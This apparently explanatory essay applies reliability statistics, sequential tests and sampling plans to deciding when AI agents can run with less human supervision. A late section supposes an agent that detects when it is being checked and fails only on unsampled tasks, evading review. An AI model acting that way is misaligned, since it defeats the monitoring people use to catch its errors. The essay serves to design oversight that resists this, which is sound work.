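For very rare failures, the prior in a Bayesian analysis may account for nearly all of the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini give the case of engineers who want a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000. With the gamma prior used earlier for correction rates, the chance of lasting another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

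$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}$$

If $a = 1$, the median time to failure is $b + t_0$. The successful test adds 1,000 hours to the median, so the engineers can reach a million hours only if $b$ is 999,000, which means they already believed before the test that the median was 999,000 hours.

With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the analyst does not have to choose a complete prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who makes a claim about a system without being certain of it, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The analyst accepts the expert's stated confidence in the claim and assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that confidence.

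Suppose an expert has confidence $\theta$ that an agent's severe-failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ per task, and the team needs it to be at most a higher limit $p$. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ tasks without a severe failure, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

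If the expert is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and the team's limit is 1 in 10,000, about 8,300 tasks without a failure raise the confidence that the limit is met to 95%. The rule of three would require 30,000, although its 95% describes how often the method is right in repeated use. If the expert starts with only 50% confidence, the Bayesian calculation requires about 32,700 tasks. If the expert is 90% confident only that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the same as the limit, the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however long the test lasts, because the expert's remaining doubt could concern a rate so slightly above the limit that no test could distinguish it from an acceptable one.

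The method depends on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development process that has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous projects. Without other knowledge, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 86% after five successes. Even that figure holds only if the new project resembles the old ones and somebody has verified that the earlier products met their targets.

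*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends starting from prior confidence in a car, because nobody would develop one without precautions that justify some trust in it. It is a December 2025 mailing-list post by a researcher who reworked RAND's problem with colleagues. According to the post, the usual assumption that conditions stay the same is normally wrong, but the calculation is still useful because a claim that fails under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

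### Needing a less extreme rate

Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the system around the software so that safety doesn't depend on the software being nearly perfect. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

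A company can do the same for an agent that deletes files. If it keeps backups that restore lost data within an hour, most wrongful deletions become ordinary mistakes that happen often enough to count. Permanent loss then requires both a wrongful deletion and a failed backup. The company should keep the backups out of the agent's reach, so that one mistaken command can't cause both.

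## Tests that clear an agent for less supervision

Once safeguards have made an agent's remaining mistakes tolerable, a team can test whether the agent still needs close supervision. Engineers call this a *reliability demonstration*. The team sets the pass mark in advance, runs the agent under full supervision, and reduces supervision only if the agent passes.

Agent A needed 60 corrections in 1,000 tasks, so it would fail any strict test. Suppose its developer rebuilds it as Agent F and claims that F needs only one correction per 1,000 tasks (F and all its figures are invented). The company would let an agent with that rate work unsupervised, but not one that needs three.

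### Two rates and two risks

The company needs both an acceptable and an unacceptable rate because no test of reasonable length can distinguish 2.9 corrections per 1,000 tasks from 3.1. The company can then err by clearing an agent that needs three corrections per 1,000 or by holding back an agent that needs only one.

The usual names for these risks come from purchasing, and the best-known plans for controlling them are in military test standards. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments for Engineering, Development Qualification, and Production*, known as MIL-HDBK-781, defines the *consumer's risk* as the probability of accepting equipment whose true mean time between failures is at the unacceptable value, and the *producer's risk* as the probability of rejecting equipment whose true mean time is at the acceptable value.

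The ratio between the two values is the *discrimination ratio*, which is 3 for Agent F. A British defence manual from SaRS, the Safety and Reliability Society, gives a range of 1.5 to 3 for workable plans, with 2 a common choice. A larger ratio shortens the test, but the developer then needs a much better agent to be reasonably sure of passing.

No standard sets values for the two risks. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, gives no defaults, and each programme is expected to justify its own values. The examples below use 5% for both.

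### Tests of fixed length

The simplest plan passes an agent only if it needs no corrections during the test. To be 95% confident that the agent's rate is below the limit, the team needs an exposure of 3 divided by the limit rate (the rule of three), or 1,000 tasks for a limit of 3 corrections per 1,000 tasks. An agent whose true rate is a fraction $f$ of the limit passes with probability $e^{-3f}$, which is 5% at the limit, 22% at half the limit and 74% at a tenth of it. If the developer's claim about Agent F is true, F has only a 37% chance of passing.

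A longer test that allows a few corrections gives good agents a better chance of passing without making it easier for bad ones to pass. Under every plan below, an agent whose correction rate equals the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

| Corrections allowed | Tasks | Passes at 0.3 per 1,000 | Passes at 1 per 1,000 | Passes at 1.5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 74% | 37% | 22% |
| 1 | 1,580 | 92% | 53% | 31% |
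| 2 | 2,100 | 97% | 65% | 39% |
| 5 | 3,500 | over 99% | 86% | 57% |
| 9 | 5,240 | over 99% | 96% | 73% |

Each row gives points on an *operating characteristic curve*, which plots the chance of passing against the true rate. The last row is the shortest fixed plan that keeps both risks at 5% or less.

The Department of Defense handbook works through a similar case, in which a mean of 500 hours between failures is unacceptable, a mean of 1,000 hours is acceptable, and the buyer's and producer's risks are both set at 20%. An 800-hour test that allows no failures would meet the limit on the buyer's risk but reject 55% of equipment with the acceptable mean. Reducing the producer's risk to 20% as well takes a 3,900-hour test that allows up to five failures.

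According to a 2012 slide presentation from NDIA, a US defence industry association, many programmes set the consumer's risk and the test length separately and end up with an unacceptable producer's risk. In an example from DOT&E, a test that allows one failure in 7,780 miles has a producer's risk of 58%, and a test that allows five failures in 18,550 miles still has a producer's risk of 32%. A Bayesian plan shortens the second test to 8,580 miles and lowers its producer's risk to 5%, but it relies on earlier evidence about the system, which may no longer apply to a rebuilt agent.

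The producer's risk also matters to the buyer because it affects what share of the cleared agents are bad. A 5% consumer's risk means only that 5% of bad agents pass. Suppose a company tests 100 agents, of which 80 need three corrections per 1,000 tasks and 20 need one. The zero-correction plan would pass about 4 bad agents and 7 good ones, so roughly a third of the cleared agents would be bad. The nine-correction plan would pass about 4 bad agents and 19 good ones, reducing the bad share to about a sixth.

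### What full supervision has to mean

These calculations assume that the supervisor notices every mistake that needs correcting. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes promoting an agent's skills one at a time based on correction rates, but it acknowledges that a low rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers catch them, and blocking those actions from taking effect. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors, and real errors are equally easy to spot, the zero-correction test for Agent F should last 1,250 tasks instead of 1,000.

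A second copy of the agent's own model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports thousands of test missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent act unattended after enough approved actions in a row. According to the paper, even a long series of approvals could be misleading, because a careful reviewer would have stopped the harmful actions. The series would then reflect how well the reviewer worked, not how the agent would perform alone. The team can fix this by counting every rejected action that would have caused harm as a required correction and keeping it in the total.

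The rule in that paper instead resets the count to zero after a rejection and lets the agent start again. With unlimited attempts, every agent passes eventually. If Agent F needed 1,000 tasks in a row without a correction, it would pass after an average of about 1,700 tasks at its claimed rate and about 6,300 at the unacceptable rate.

### Why a team can't keep checking a fixed test

Repeatedly checking a test designed for a fixed number of tasks also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a team tests for a difference between two equally good agents at the 5% level after each fifth of the planned tasks, stopping as soon as it finds one. The chance of a false alarm is then about 14% instead of 5%. It would be 23% if each check used separate data, but later checks include the earlier results and so tend to agree with them. If the team kept checking forever, a false alarm would be certain.

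The demonstration plans fail in the same way. Suppose the team starts with the plan that allows zero corrections and, each time the agent exceeds the allowance, extends the test to the length that allows one more, up to four. An agent at the limit rate has a 5% chance of passing each plan on its own, but about a 12% chance of passing at least one.

The team can safely stop a test early once the result can no longer change. In the plan that allows nine corrections, the team can fail the agent at the tenth without affecting either risk.

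Some promotion rules for agents involve repeated checks of weak evidence. *The Digital Apprentice* requires, among other conditions, that the correction rate in the latest window of work be lower than three windows earlier. With windows of 50 tasks, an agent whose underlying rate stayed at 6% would meet this condition about 41% of the time. The framework also records whether a person has authorised the promotion, and that person should ask for stronger evidence than this comparison.

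Testing many kinds of work at once also raises the chance of wrongly clearing the agent. If a company tests ten kinds of task separately and the agent is at the limit on all of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The company can divide the 5% chance of error allowed per test by ten, which lengthens each zero-correction test from 1,000 tasks to about 1,770. *Holm's method*, which is less strict, holds the strongest result to a tenth of the 5%, the next strongest to a ninth, and so on until one fails. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses a weighted version to decide which steps of a workflow to automate, based on experts' evaluations of each step.

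### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, lets a team check the result after every task. It compares how probable the log would be at the unacceptable rate $\lambda_1$ and at the acceptable rate $\lambda_0$. For $k$ corrections in $t$ tasks, the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities is

$$R = \frac{(\lambda_1 t)^k e^{-\lambda_1 t}/k!}{(\lambda_0 t)^k e^{-\lambda_0 t}/k!} = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{k} e^{-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)t}$$

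Each correction multiplies the ratio by $\lambda_1/\lambda_0$, and each task without one reduces it slightly. If $\alpha$ is the producer's risk and $\beta$ the consumer's risk, the team stops when

$$R \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\ \text{(clear the agent)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad R \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\ \text{(hold it back)}$$

With 5% for both risks, the thresholds are 1/19 and 19. Each log that ends in clearance is at most one nineteenth as probable for a bad agent as for a good one. The probabilities of these logs add up to the agent's chance of clearance, so a bad agent's chance is at most one nineteenth of a good agent's, or about 5%. The same reasoning limits the chance of holding back a good agent. It applies wherever a log ends, so checking after every task doesn't raise either limit.

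For Agent F, $\lambda_0 = 0.001$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.003$. Taking logarithms turns the clearance rule into

$$k\ln 3 - 0.002\,t \le -\ln 19 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\ln 19 + k\ln 3}{0.002} \approx 1{,}472 + 549k$$

The team therefore clears F after 1,472 tasks without a correction, and each correction adds 549 tasks to that requirement. The team holds F back if $t \le 549k - 1{,}472$. On a graph of corrections against tasks, the two limits are parallel lines, and the test continues while the log stays between them.

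| Corrections so far | Clear F after | Hold F back if they came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,472 tasks | – |
| 1 | 2,021 tasks | – |
| 2 | 2,571 tasks | – |
| 3 | 3,120 tasks | 175 tasks |
| 4 | 3,669 tasks | 725 tasks |
| 5 | 4,219 tasks | 1,274 tasks |

Suppose F's first correction comes at task 900 and its second at task 1,700. The team would clear F at task 2,571 if no third correction came before then. Three corrections within about the first 175 tasks would end the test with a decision against F, but one or two would never be enough.

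The test averages about 3,000 tasks if F is as good as claimed, compared with 5,240 for the fixed plan with similar risks. If F is at the unacceptable rate, it averages about 2,300, compared with about 3,300 for a fixed plan that stops at the tenth correction. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same two risks has a lower average length at either rate.

The rates chosen in the first step greatly affect how many tasks the test takes. If the company raised the acceptable rate to 1.5 per 1,000, making the discrimination ratio 2, the test would take nearly 6,000 tasks on average for an agent at that rate.

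### Agents between the two rates

*Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026), which applies Wald's test to AI models and measures how many tokens it uses, states its error guarantee only for agents at or below the acceptable rate, or at or above the unacceptable one. For agents between the two rates, the result depends partly on luck. An agent that needs two corrections per 1,000 tasks, for example, would pass F's test about 40% of the time. A company that can't accept such an agent should set a lower unacceptable rate.

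Tests also last longest when the agent's true correction rate is between the two rates. At about 1.8 corrections per 1,000 tasks, corrections raise the ratio as fast as clean tasks lower it. The test then takes about 4,400 tasks on average, and roughly one in twelve tests would take more than 10,000 tasks.

The Department of Defense handbook therefore truncates its sequential tests by setting a maximum length. In its example, the unacceptable mean time between failures is 100 hours, the acceptable mean is 200, and both risks are 10%. Equipment passes after about 440 hours without a failure, and the test can't last longer than 15 failures or 2,060 hours. The same method would end F's test no later than the tenth correction or about 5,430 tasks. The handbook advises managers to budget and schedule for the maximum, since the actual length can vary widely.

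Truncation changes the risks slightly, so the handbook adjusts the threshold for rejection. The actual risks of its standard plans are still not round numbers. For example, the plan with a discrimination ratio of 3 and the lower pair of risks has a producer's risk of 11.1% and a consumer's risk of 10.9%. For programmes short of time, the handbook also has plans with a ratio of 1.5 and risks of about 30%. A risk that high might be tolerable for an agent whose mistakes are easy to undo, but not for one that can delete customer data.

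### When corrections cluster during the test

Wald's test counts each correction as separate evidence, so clustering can cause errors in either direction. One faulty configuration file could cause three corrections in an afternoon and make a good agent fail. A bad agent could pass if most test tasks came from users whose work rarely causes trouble.

If F's corrections clustered as strongly as Agent A's, with a design effect of 3.45, both risks would rise from 5% to around 30%, by a normal approximation. The team can roughly adjust for this by dividing the logarithm of the ratio by the design effect before comparing it with the thresholds. It would then clear F only after about 5,080 tasks without a correction.

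A team can also decide before the test to count corrections with the same cause as one event. The handbook calls these *pattern failures*, meaning repeated failures of the same part through the same mechanism. But the test then measures how often new causes appear, and the company still needs to know how many corrections each cause produces before somebody fixes it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a sequential test that doesn't assume independence. It belongs to a family of methods that also allow monitoring without a planned end.

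### Sequential tests of robots

Robotics researchers have a strong reason to stop a test early, because a person has to reset the scene after every trial. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for comparing the success rates of two robot policies, the learned programs that control a robot. The researcher chooses a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% risk of a false result evenly over them. With a maximum of 500, the risk allowed so far grows by 0.01 percentage points with each trial. A computer works out in advance which combinations of successes and failures justify stopping at each point.

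Snyder and colleagues also simulated repeating a standard fixed-length test after every trial. The test's false-positive rate exceeded the 5% limit, while the rates for STEP and two older sequential methods stayed within it.

They then applied STEP to the recorded results of real and simulated robots.

| Task | Success rates compared | Trials run per policy | STEP's decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
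| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
| Putting a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking a cube (simulated) | 0% and 3.0% | 500 | 225 |

The ranges reflect different maximum lengths. The spill task compared one policy in familiar and unfamiliar scenes. On the three simulated tasks together, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than the older sequential methods, which needed 554 and 578. Running all the planned trials would have taken 1,500.

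Even with these savings, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a reliable decision on the carrot task would take a maximum of about 500 trials if the observed success rates were the true ones, far more than robotics researchers usually run. STEP also assumes independent trials, which a laboratory can arrange by choosing each starting position at random. A company testing an agent on its daily work has less control over which tasks arrive together.

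### Sequential tests of language agents

Several papers from 2026 apply Wald's sequential test to agents built on language models. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses it to check whether an agent has become worse after a change to its model, prompt or tools. In one example, the acceptable success rate is 90%, the unacceptable rate is 80%, the risk of a false alarm is 5% and the risk of missing the decline is 10%. *AgentAssay* reports that a fixed-length test needs 109 trials, while the sequential test needs 52 if the agent is sound or 34 if it has become worse.

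These savings look too large. The report's own formulas give about 54 sequential trials in both cases, and a fixed test of the same two rates would need about 100, so the saving is a little under half. Bhardwaj also reports that the method used 78% fewer trials in experiments with three kinds of agent task. That figure is plausible for agents far from the dividing line, since an agent that never failed would pass after 20 trials.

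Wald's formula also requires the team to fix the two rates in advance. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tests whether an agent can safely replace several reasoning steps with a stored shortcut. The pass mark depends on the agent's accuracy without the shortcut, which has to be estimated from a limited number of runs. If the team treats that estimate as exact, the chance of approving a bad shortcut can exceed the stated limit. A company would make the same mistake if it required Agent F to be no worse than an older agent and treated the older agent's observed rate as exact. It should compare the two agents directly, as STEP does, so that the test allows for uncertainty in both rates.

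In the same paper, certification restarts whenever the agent receives notice of a change that could affect the shortcut. If Agent F's developer replaced its model after clearance, the company would have to restore full supervision and restart the test from zero tasks. Testing a good version would take an average of three days at 1,000 tasks a day, but two months at 50 tasks a day. In two months, the developer might release the next version before the test was over.

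## Measuring while supervision is being reduced

Suppose Agent F passes its test and the company stops supervising every task. Reviewers now examine a random tenth of F's work after it is finished. Fewer checks find fewer failures, so the log will look better even if F gets worse. (A *failure* here is a task that needed a correction, whether or not anyone noticed.)

If reviewers catch 80% of the failures in the tasks they examine, each failure has only an 8% chance of being found ($0.1 \times 0.8$). Thirty thousand tasks with no finding therefore count as 2,400 fully checked ones. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.25 per 1,000 tasks, whereas 30,000 perfectly checked tasks would give 0.1. If reviewers examine a share $f$ of $N$ tasks and catch a share $d$ of the failures in them, the bound after no findings is

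$$\frac{3}{f\,d\,N}$$

At F's claimed rate of one per 1,000, those 30,000 tasks would contain about 30 failures. Reviewers would find 2.4 of them on average, with a 9% chance of finding none. If reviewers examine every task, they must go 3,750 tasks without finding a failure to bring the bound down to one per 1,000. At 1,000 tasks a day, that takes about four days. It takes 38 days if they examine a tenth of the tasks and just over a year if they examine a hundredth.

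### Choosing which tasks to review

The calculation assumes that a computer picks the tasks to review at random. Reviewers who choose suspicious-looking tasks may find more failures, but nobody can then work out how many failures the other tasks contain. A team can use both methods, as long as it estimates the failure rate from tasks whose chance of review it knows.

That chance doesn't have to be the same for every task. The analyst can weight each failure by one divided by its chance of review, $\pi_i$, and then allow for the failures that reviewers miss:

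$$\text{estimated failures} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{\text{failures found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose 3,000 of F's 30,000 tasks involve a live database. The company reviews half of these and 5% of the rest, and reviewers find six failures in the first group and three in the second. Each failure found in the first group represents two and each in the second represents 20, so the nine failures represent 72. If reviewers catch 80% of the failures in the tasks they review, the estimate is 90 failures, or 3.0 per 1,000 tasks. The estimate is rough because it depends mostly on the three failures in the second group, and one more or one fewer would change it by 25.

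### Checking the reviewers

A team also needs to measure the share $d$. Besides planting errors, it can have a second person review some of the same tasks without seeing the first person's findings. If the second reviewer finds 20 failures and the first had found 16 of them, the first reviewer's estimated detection rate is 80%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 58 to 92%, and at 58% the bound for F's 30,000 tasks would be 1.7 per 1,000 instead of 1.25. Even 1.7 could be too low, because failures that are hard for one reviewer to see are usually hard for the other.

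Approval rates don't measure how well users detect problems. Users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, but some may be approving them without reading.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

A company that monitors an agent indefinitely will probably check the failure rate every day. Ordinary 95% intervals lose their guarantee under repeated checks, just as fixed-length tests do. A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem. *Universal Inference* (2019) defines it as an infinite sequence of confidence intervals that are all valid simultaneously. With a 95% confidence sequence, the company can check as often as it likes and stop at any time, and the chance that any of the intervals excludes the true value is at most 5%.

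Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, construct one for Poisson counts. They wanted to detect quickly whether a software update increases crash reports or calls to customer support. Let $n$ be the number of failures found so far and $L$ a proposed value for the expected number. If the true rate were $r$ times as high as proposed, the log would be more probable by a factor of

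$$r^{n}e^{-(r-1)L}$$

Nobody knows which $r$ to test, so the method averages this likelihood ratio over a gamma distribution for $r$ with mean 1 and variance $1/\phi$. When $\phi = 1$, the average is

$$M = \frac{n!\;e^{L}}{(1+L)^{n+1}}$$

The interval contains every $L$ for which $M$ is at most 20.

The limit of 20 comes from *Ville's inequality*, which implies that a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. $M$ behaves like that gambler's money if the proposed values are correct, so the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever being excluded, however long the monitoring continues. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces this use of mixtures back to Ville in 1939 and Wald in 1945.

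The price is a wider interval.

| Failures found | Exact 95% interval for one look | Confidence sequence, $\phi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0 to 11.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | 0.9 to 16.4 |
| 60 | 45.8 to 77.2 | 38.3 to 88.6 |

With 60 failures, the interval is 1.6 times as wide as it would be with a single planned look, so matching that precision would take about two and a half times as much data. For F's 2,400 effective tasks without a finding, the upper bound rises from 1.25 to 2.0 per 1,000, partly because the 1.25 bound is one-sided and allows the whole 5% risk of error on that side.

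The team can choose $\phi$ to put more of the extra width at low or high failure counts. With $\phi = 10$, the interval for 60 failures narrows slightly to 39.0–86.3, but the upper limit for no failures doubles to 9.9. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) requires a mixing distribution that doesn't depend on the data, so the team has to fix $\phi$ before it starts measuring.

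If the true rate changes over time, the interval covers its average so far. Lindon and Kallus also extend the method to two streams of events, such as an old and a new version of an agent working side by side. Suppose the versions do equal amounts of work and the old one has 10 failures. A single planned comparison would need 23 failures from the new version to show a difference at the 5% level, and continuous monitoring with $\phi = 1$ would need 33. Both calculations assume independent failures, so these counts are too low if failures cluster.

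### Dodge's rule for stepping supervision down and up

An estimate of the failure rate doesn't determine how much to review next. Factories have had a rule for this since 1943, when Harold Dodge published his *continuous sampling plan* for production lines. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the original version, CSP-1. The inspector checks every item until $i$ in a row are good, and then checks only a random fraction $f$ of items. If a checked item is bad, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

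Suppose an agent fails in 1% of tasks and the company uses $i = 50$ and $f = 0.1$. Each period of full checking lasts about 65 tasks on average. Each period of sampling lasts about 1,000 tasks, of which reviewers check 100. Reviewers therefore check about 165 of every 1,065 tasks, or 15.5%. For a failure rate $p$, Dodge's formula is

$$\text{share checked} = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

If reviewers catch and fix every failure in the tasks they check, the share of all tasks with an uncaught failure is $p$ times the share not checked, or 0.84% here.

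| Failure rate | Tasks checked | Tasks with an uncaught failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 15.5% | 0.84% |
| 3% | 34% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.44% |

The last column rises with the failure rate and then falls, because an agent that fails often spends most of its time under full checking. Its highest value is 2.16%, at a failure rate of about 4%. Dodge called this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*. A company can choose this limit without knowing the agent's failure rate.

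These settings are much too loose for Agent F. Keeping uncaught failures below one per 1,000 tasks with $f = 0.1$ requires about 1,100 good tasks in a row. At F's claimed rate, reviewers would then check a quarter of its work.

The 2.16% limit also depends on reviewers finding every failure in the tasks they check. If they catch only 80% of those failures, an agent that fails in 10% of tasks leaves an uncaught failure in 3.0% of tasks, instead of 0.44%. This is already above the limit, and a worse agent leaves more uncaught failures.

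Later plans change the conditions for moving between full checking and sampling. According to Hryniewicz, a weakness of CSP-1 is that a single bad item triggers full checking, which can cause frequent, disruptive switches. Under CSP-2, the inspector returns to full checking only if a second bad item appears within the next $k$ items. This suits minor mistakes but protects less against a sudden decline, so a company would probably want a single severe failure to trigger full checking. Under CSP-5, the inspector also checks the whole segment from which the bad item came. This is practical for agents because reviewers can still examine the unsampled tasks in the logs.

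A plan by Belyaev makes it harder to reach sampling by luck. If a failure interrupts a run of good tasks, the next run has to be longer. For example, if the required run starts at $i = 50$ tasks and the agent fails on the 20th, it then needs 80 good tasks in a row. In the long run, an agent that fails in 2% of tasks or more stays under full checking. Multi-level plans lower the sampling fraction in steps when the agent has a good record.

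### When failures cluster or the agent can tell it is being checked

Dodge assumed that every item has the same chance of being bad, independently of the others. Derman, Johns and Lieberman call this statistical control in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*. Bursts of failures break this assumption. Suppose an agent alternates between 60 good tasks and 10 failures. The good stretch is long enough to end full checking, so every burst begins while reviewers are checking only a sample. On average, 5.9 of the 10 failures go uncaught, which is 8.4% of all tasks and four times the supposed limit. If the same failures came at random, the plan would check nearly everything and fewer than 0.1% of tasks would have an uncaught failure.

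Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still has a limit without statistical control, but a different one. In the worst case, every task is good during full checking and every task fails during sampling. Full checking then lasts 50 tasks. Sampling lasts 10 on average, and the reviewer catches only the last. That leaves 9 uncaught failures in every 60 tasks:

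$$\frac{1-f}{1+fi} = \frac{0.9}{6} = 15\%$$

Critics of this limit consider such conditions hardly realistic. Hryniewicz cites White's 1965 finding that the limit describes a process run by an omniscient "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. Machines on a production line don't behave that way, but an agent could come closer if it can tell which stage it is in, for example because full checking means waiting for approval. The pattern could also arise without anyone intending it, if users save their hardest tasks for periods when the agent doesn't have to wait.

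The plan assumes that even an adversarial agent can't tell which tasks reviewers will sample. If an agent could tell, and failed only on unsampled tasks, reviewers would never find a failure and the plan would give no protection. The company should therefore choose the sample after each task is finished, and keep the agent's instructions and permissions the same during full checking and sampling. It should also compare failure rates between the two stages. A clearly higher rate in the sampled tasks would suggest that performance depends on the stage.

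### Detecting drift

An agent can get worse without a version change, for instance when users bring new kinds of work. A running average reacts slowly to such a change. If F has 30 failures in its first 30,000 tasks and 9 in the next 3,000, its failure rate has tripled, but the overall average has risen only from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000.

A *cumulative-sum chart* reacts faster because it doesn't let an old good record offset recent failures. It uses the same evidence as Wald's test, but its score can't fall below zero. After $x$ more reviewed tasks with $k$ failures, the new score is

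$$S_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; S + k\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0) - (\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\,x\big)$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the acceptable rate of failures found and $\lambda_1$ the unacceptable one. For one and three failures per 1,000 reviewed tasks, each failure adds 1.1 and each reviewed task subtracts 0.002. The team investigates when the score passes a threshold.

| Threshold | Average reviewed tasks before a false alarm | Average reviewed tasks to detect a tripled rate |
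|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27,000 | 1,900 |
| 4 | 81,000 | 2,600 |

If reviewers examine 100 of F's 1,000 daily tasks, the higher threshold gives a false alarm about every two years but takes 26 days to detect a tripled rate. With full review, detection would take less than three days. Pan and colleagues advise choosing such rules by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of delay. They also recommend monitoring an agent's inputs, which can reveal new kinds of requests before there are enough failures to trigger an alarm.

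If reviewers tire and begin to miss more failures, the score falls and F seems to improve. The chart can't distinguish this from a real improvement. Planting errors at a steady rate throughout the monitoring period lets the team separately track what share of errors reviewers catch.

### Reliability growth

Engineers use *reliability growth models* when they expect repeated fixes to lower the failure rate. A common one is the power law, in which the expected number of failures in the first $t$ tasks is

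$$E[N(t)] = a\,t^{b}$$

The rate is constant if $b = 1$ and falls if $b$ is below 1. Suppose a new agent has 40 failures in its first 10,000 tasks and 20 in the next 10,000. Then $b$ is $\log(60/40)/\log 2$, or 0.58. The model's estimate of the current rate is 1.8 failures per 1,000 tasks, below the average of 3.0 over all 20,000 tasks. It predicts 30 failures in the next 20,000 tasks.

The company would get the same log if the failure rate stayed the same and it halved its reviews after the first 10,000 tasks. Using reviewed tasks as the exposure would show that the rate hadn't changed, since 40 failures in 10,000 reviewed tasks and 20 in 5,000 are both four per 1,000.

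A smooth curve also fits poorly when a developer replaces an agent's whole model at once. Pan and colleagues recommend including the model version, tools and memory policy in the analysis, so that the rate can jump when one of them changes.

### How much evidence survives a change

When a developer changes an agent, the company can discard the old record, keep part of it, or run a short test to check whether the record still applies.

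Discarding the old model's intervention record is the safest choice after a change of model, because the new model may fail on tasks that the old one handled well. But this restarts the clearance test from zero, and the next version may arrive before the test is over. Pan and colleagues call for retesting the parts that a change affects.

A *discounted prior* keeps some of the old evidence. Suppose F's old version had 20 failures in 20,000 fully reviewed tasks. If the company gives this record a weight of 10%, it counts as 2 failures in 2,000 tasks. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the new version's failure rate, starting from a flat prior before any evidence.

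| Weight on the old record (invented) | New version: 0 failures in 500 tasks | New version: 3 failures in 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 per 1,000 | 15.5 per 1,000 |
| 10% | 2.5 per 1,000 | 4.2 per 1,000 |
| Full | 1.4 per 1,000 | 1.6 per 1,000 |

In the last column, the new version has failed six times as often as the old one, but with full weight on the old record, the bound hardly changes. Even a weight of 10% gives a bound below the new version's observed rate of 6 per 1,000. The company should set the weight before it sees the new results, ideally based on how much rates changed between earlier versions.

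Researchers who assess safety-critical software also use evidence from related systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows the past operation of similar software to influence an assessor's confidence before testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that uses operating data from before a change to support claims about safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. Much of the argument depends on that assumption. If a team is 95% confident that the old version met the limit and 90% confident that the change made nothing worse, then in the worst case the old record supports only 85% confidence that the new version meets the limit.

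A short requalification suits small changes, such as a reworded prompt. The team could rerun a set of past tasks on both versions and then fully review the next 300 live tasks. If the failure rate were 1% or more, those 300 tasks would very probably include at least one failure. But if the rate had risen from one to three per 1,000, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no failures.

The company can also limit the damage from a bad version by expanding its use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes *confidence bootstrapping*, in which each stage depends on a conservative bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period. A longer record of safe operation can support a longer period.

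### What companies have published

There is little public information about companies that reduce review based on measured rates. Many Claude Code users review less as they gain experience, because they trust the agent more rather than because it has met a published threshold.

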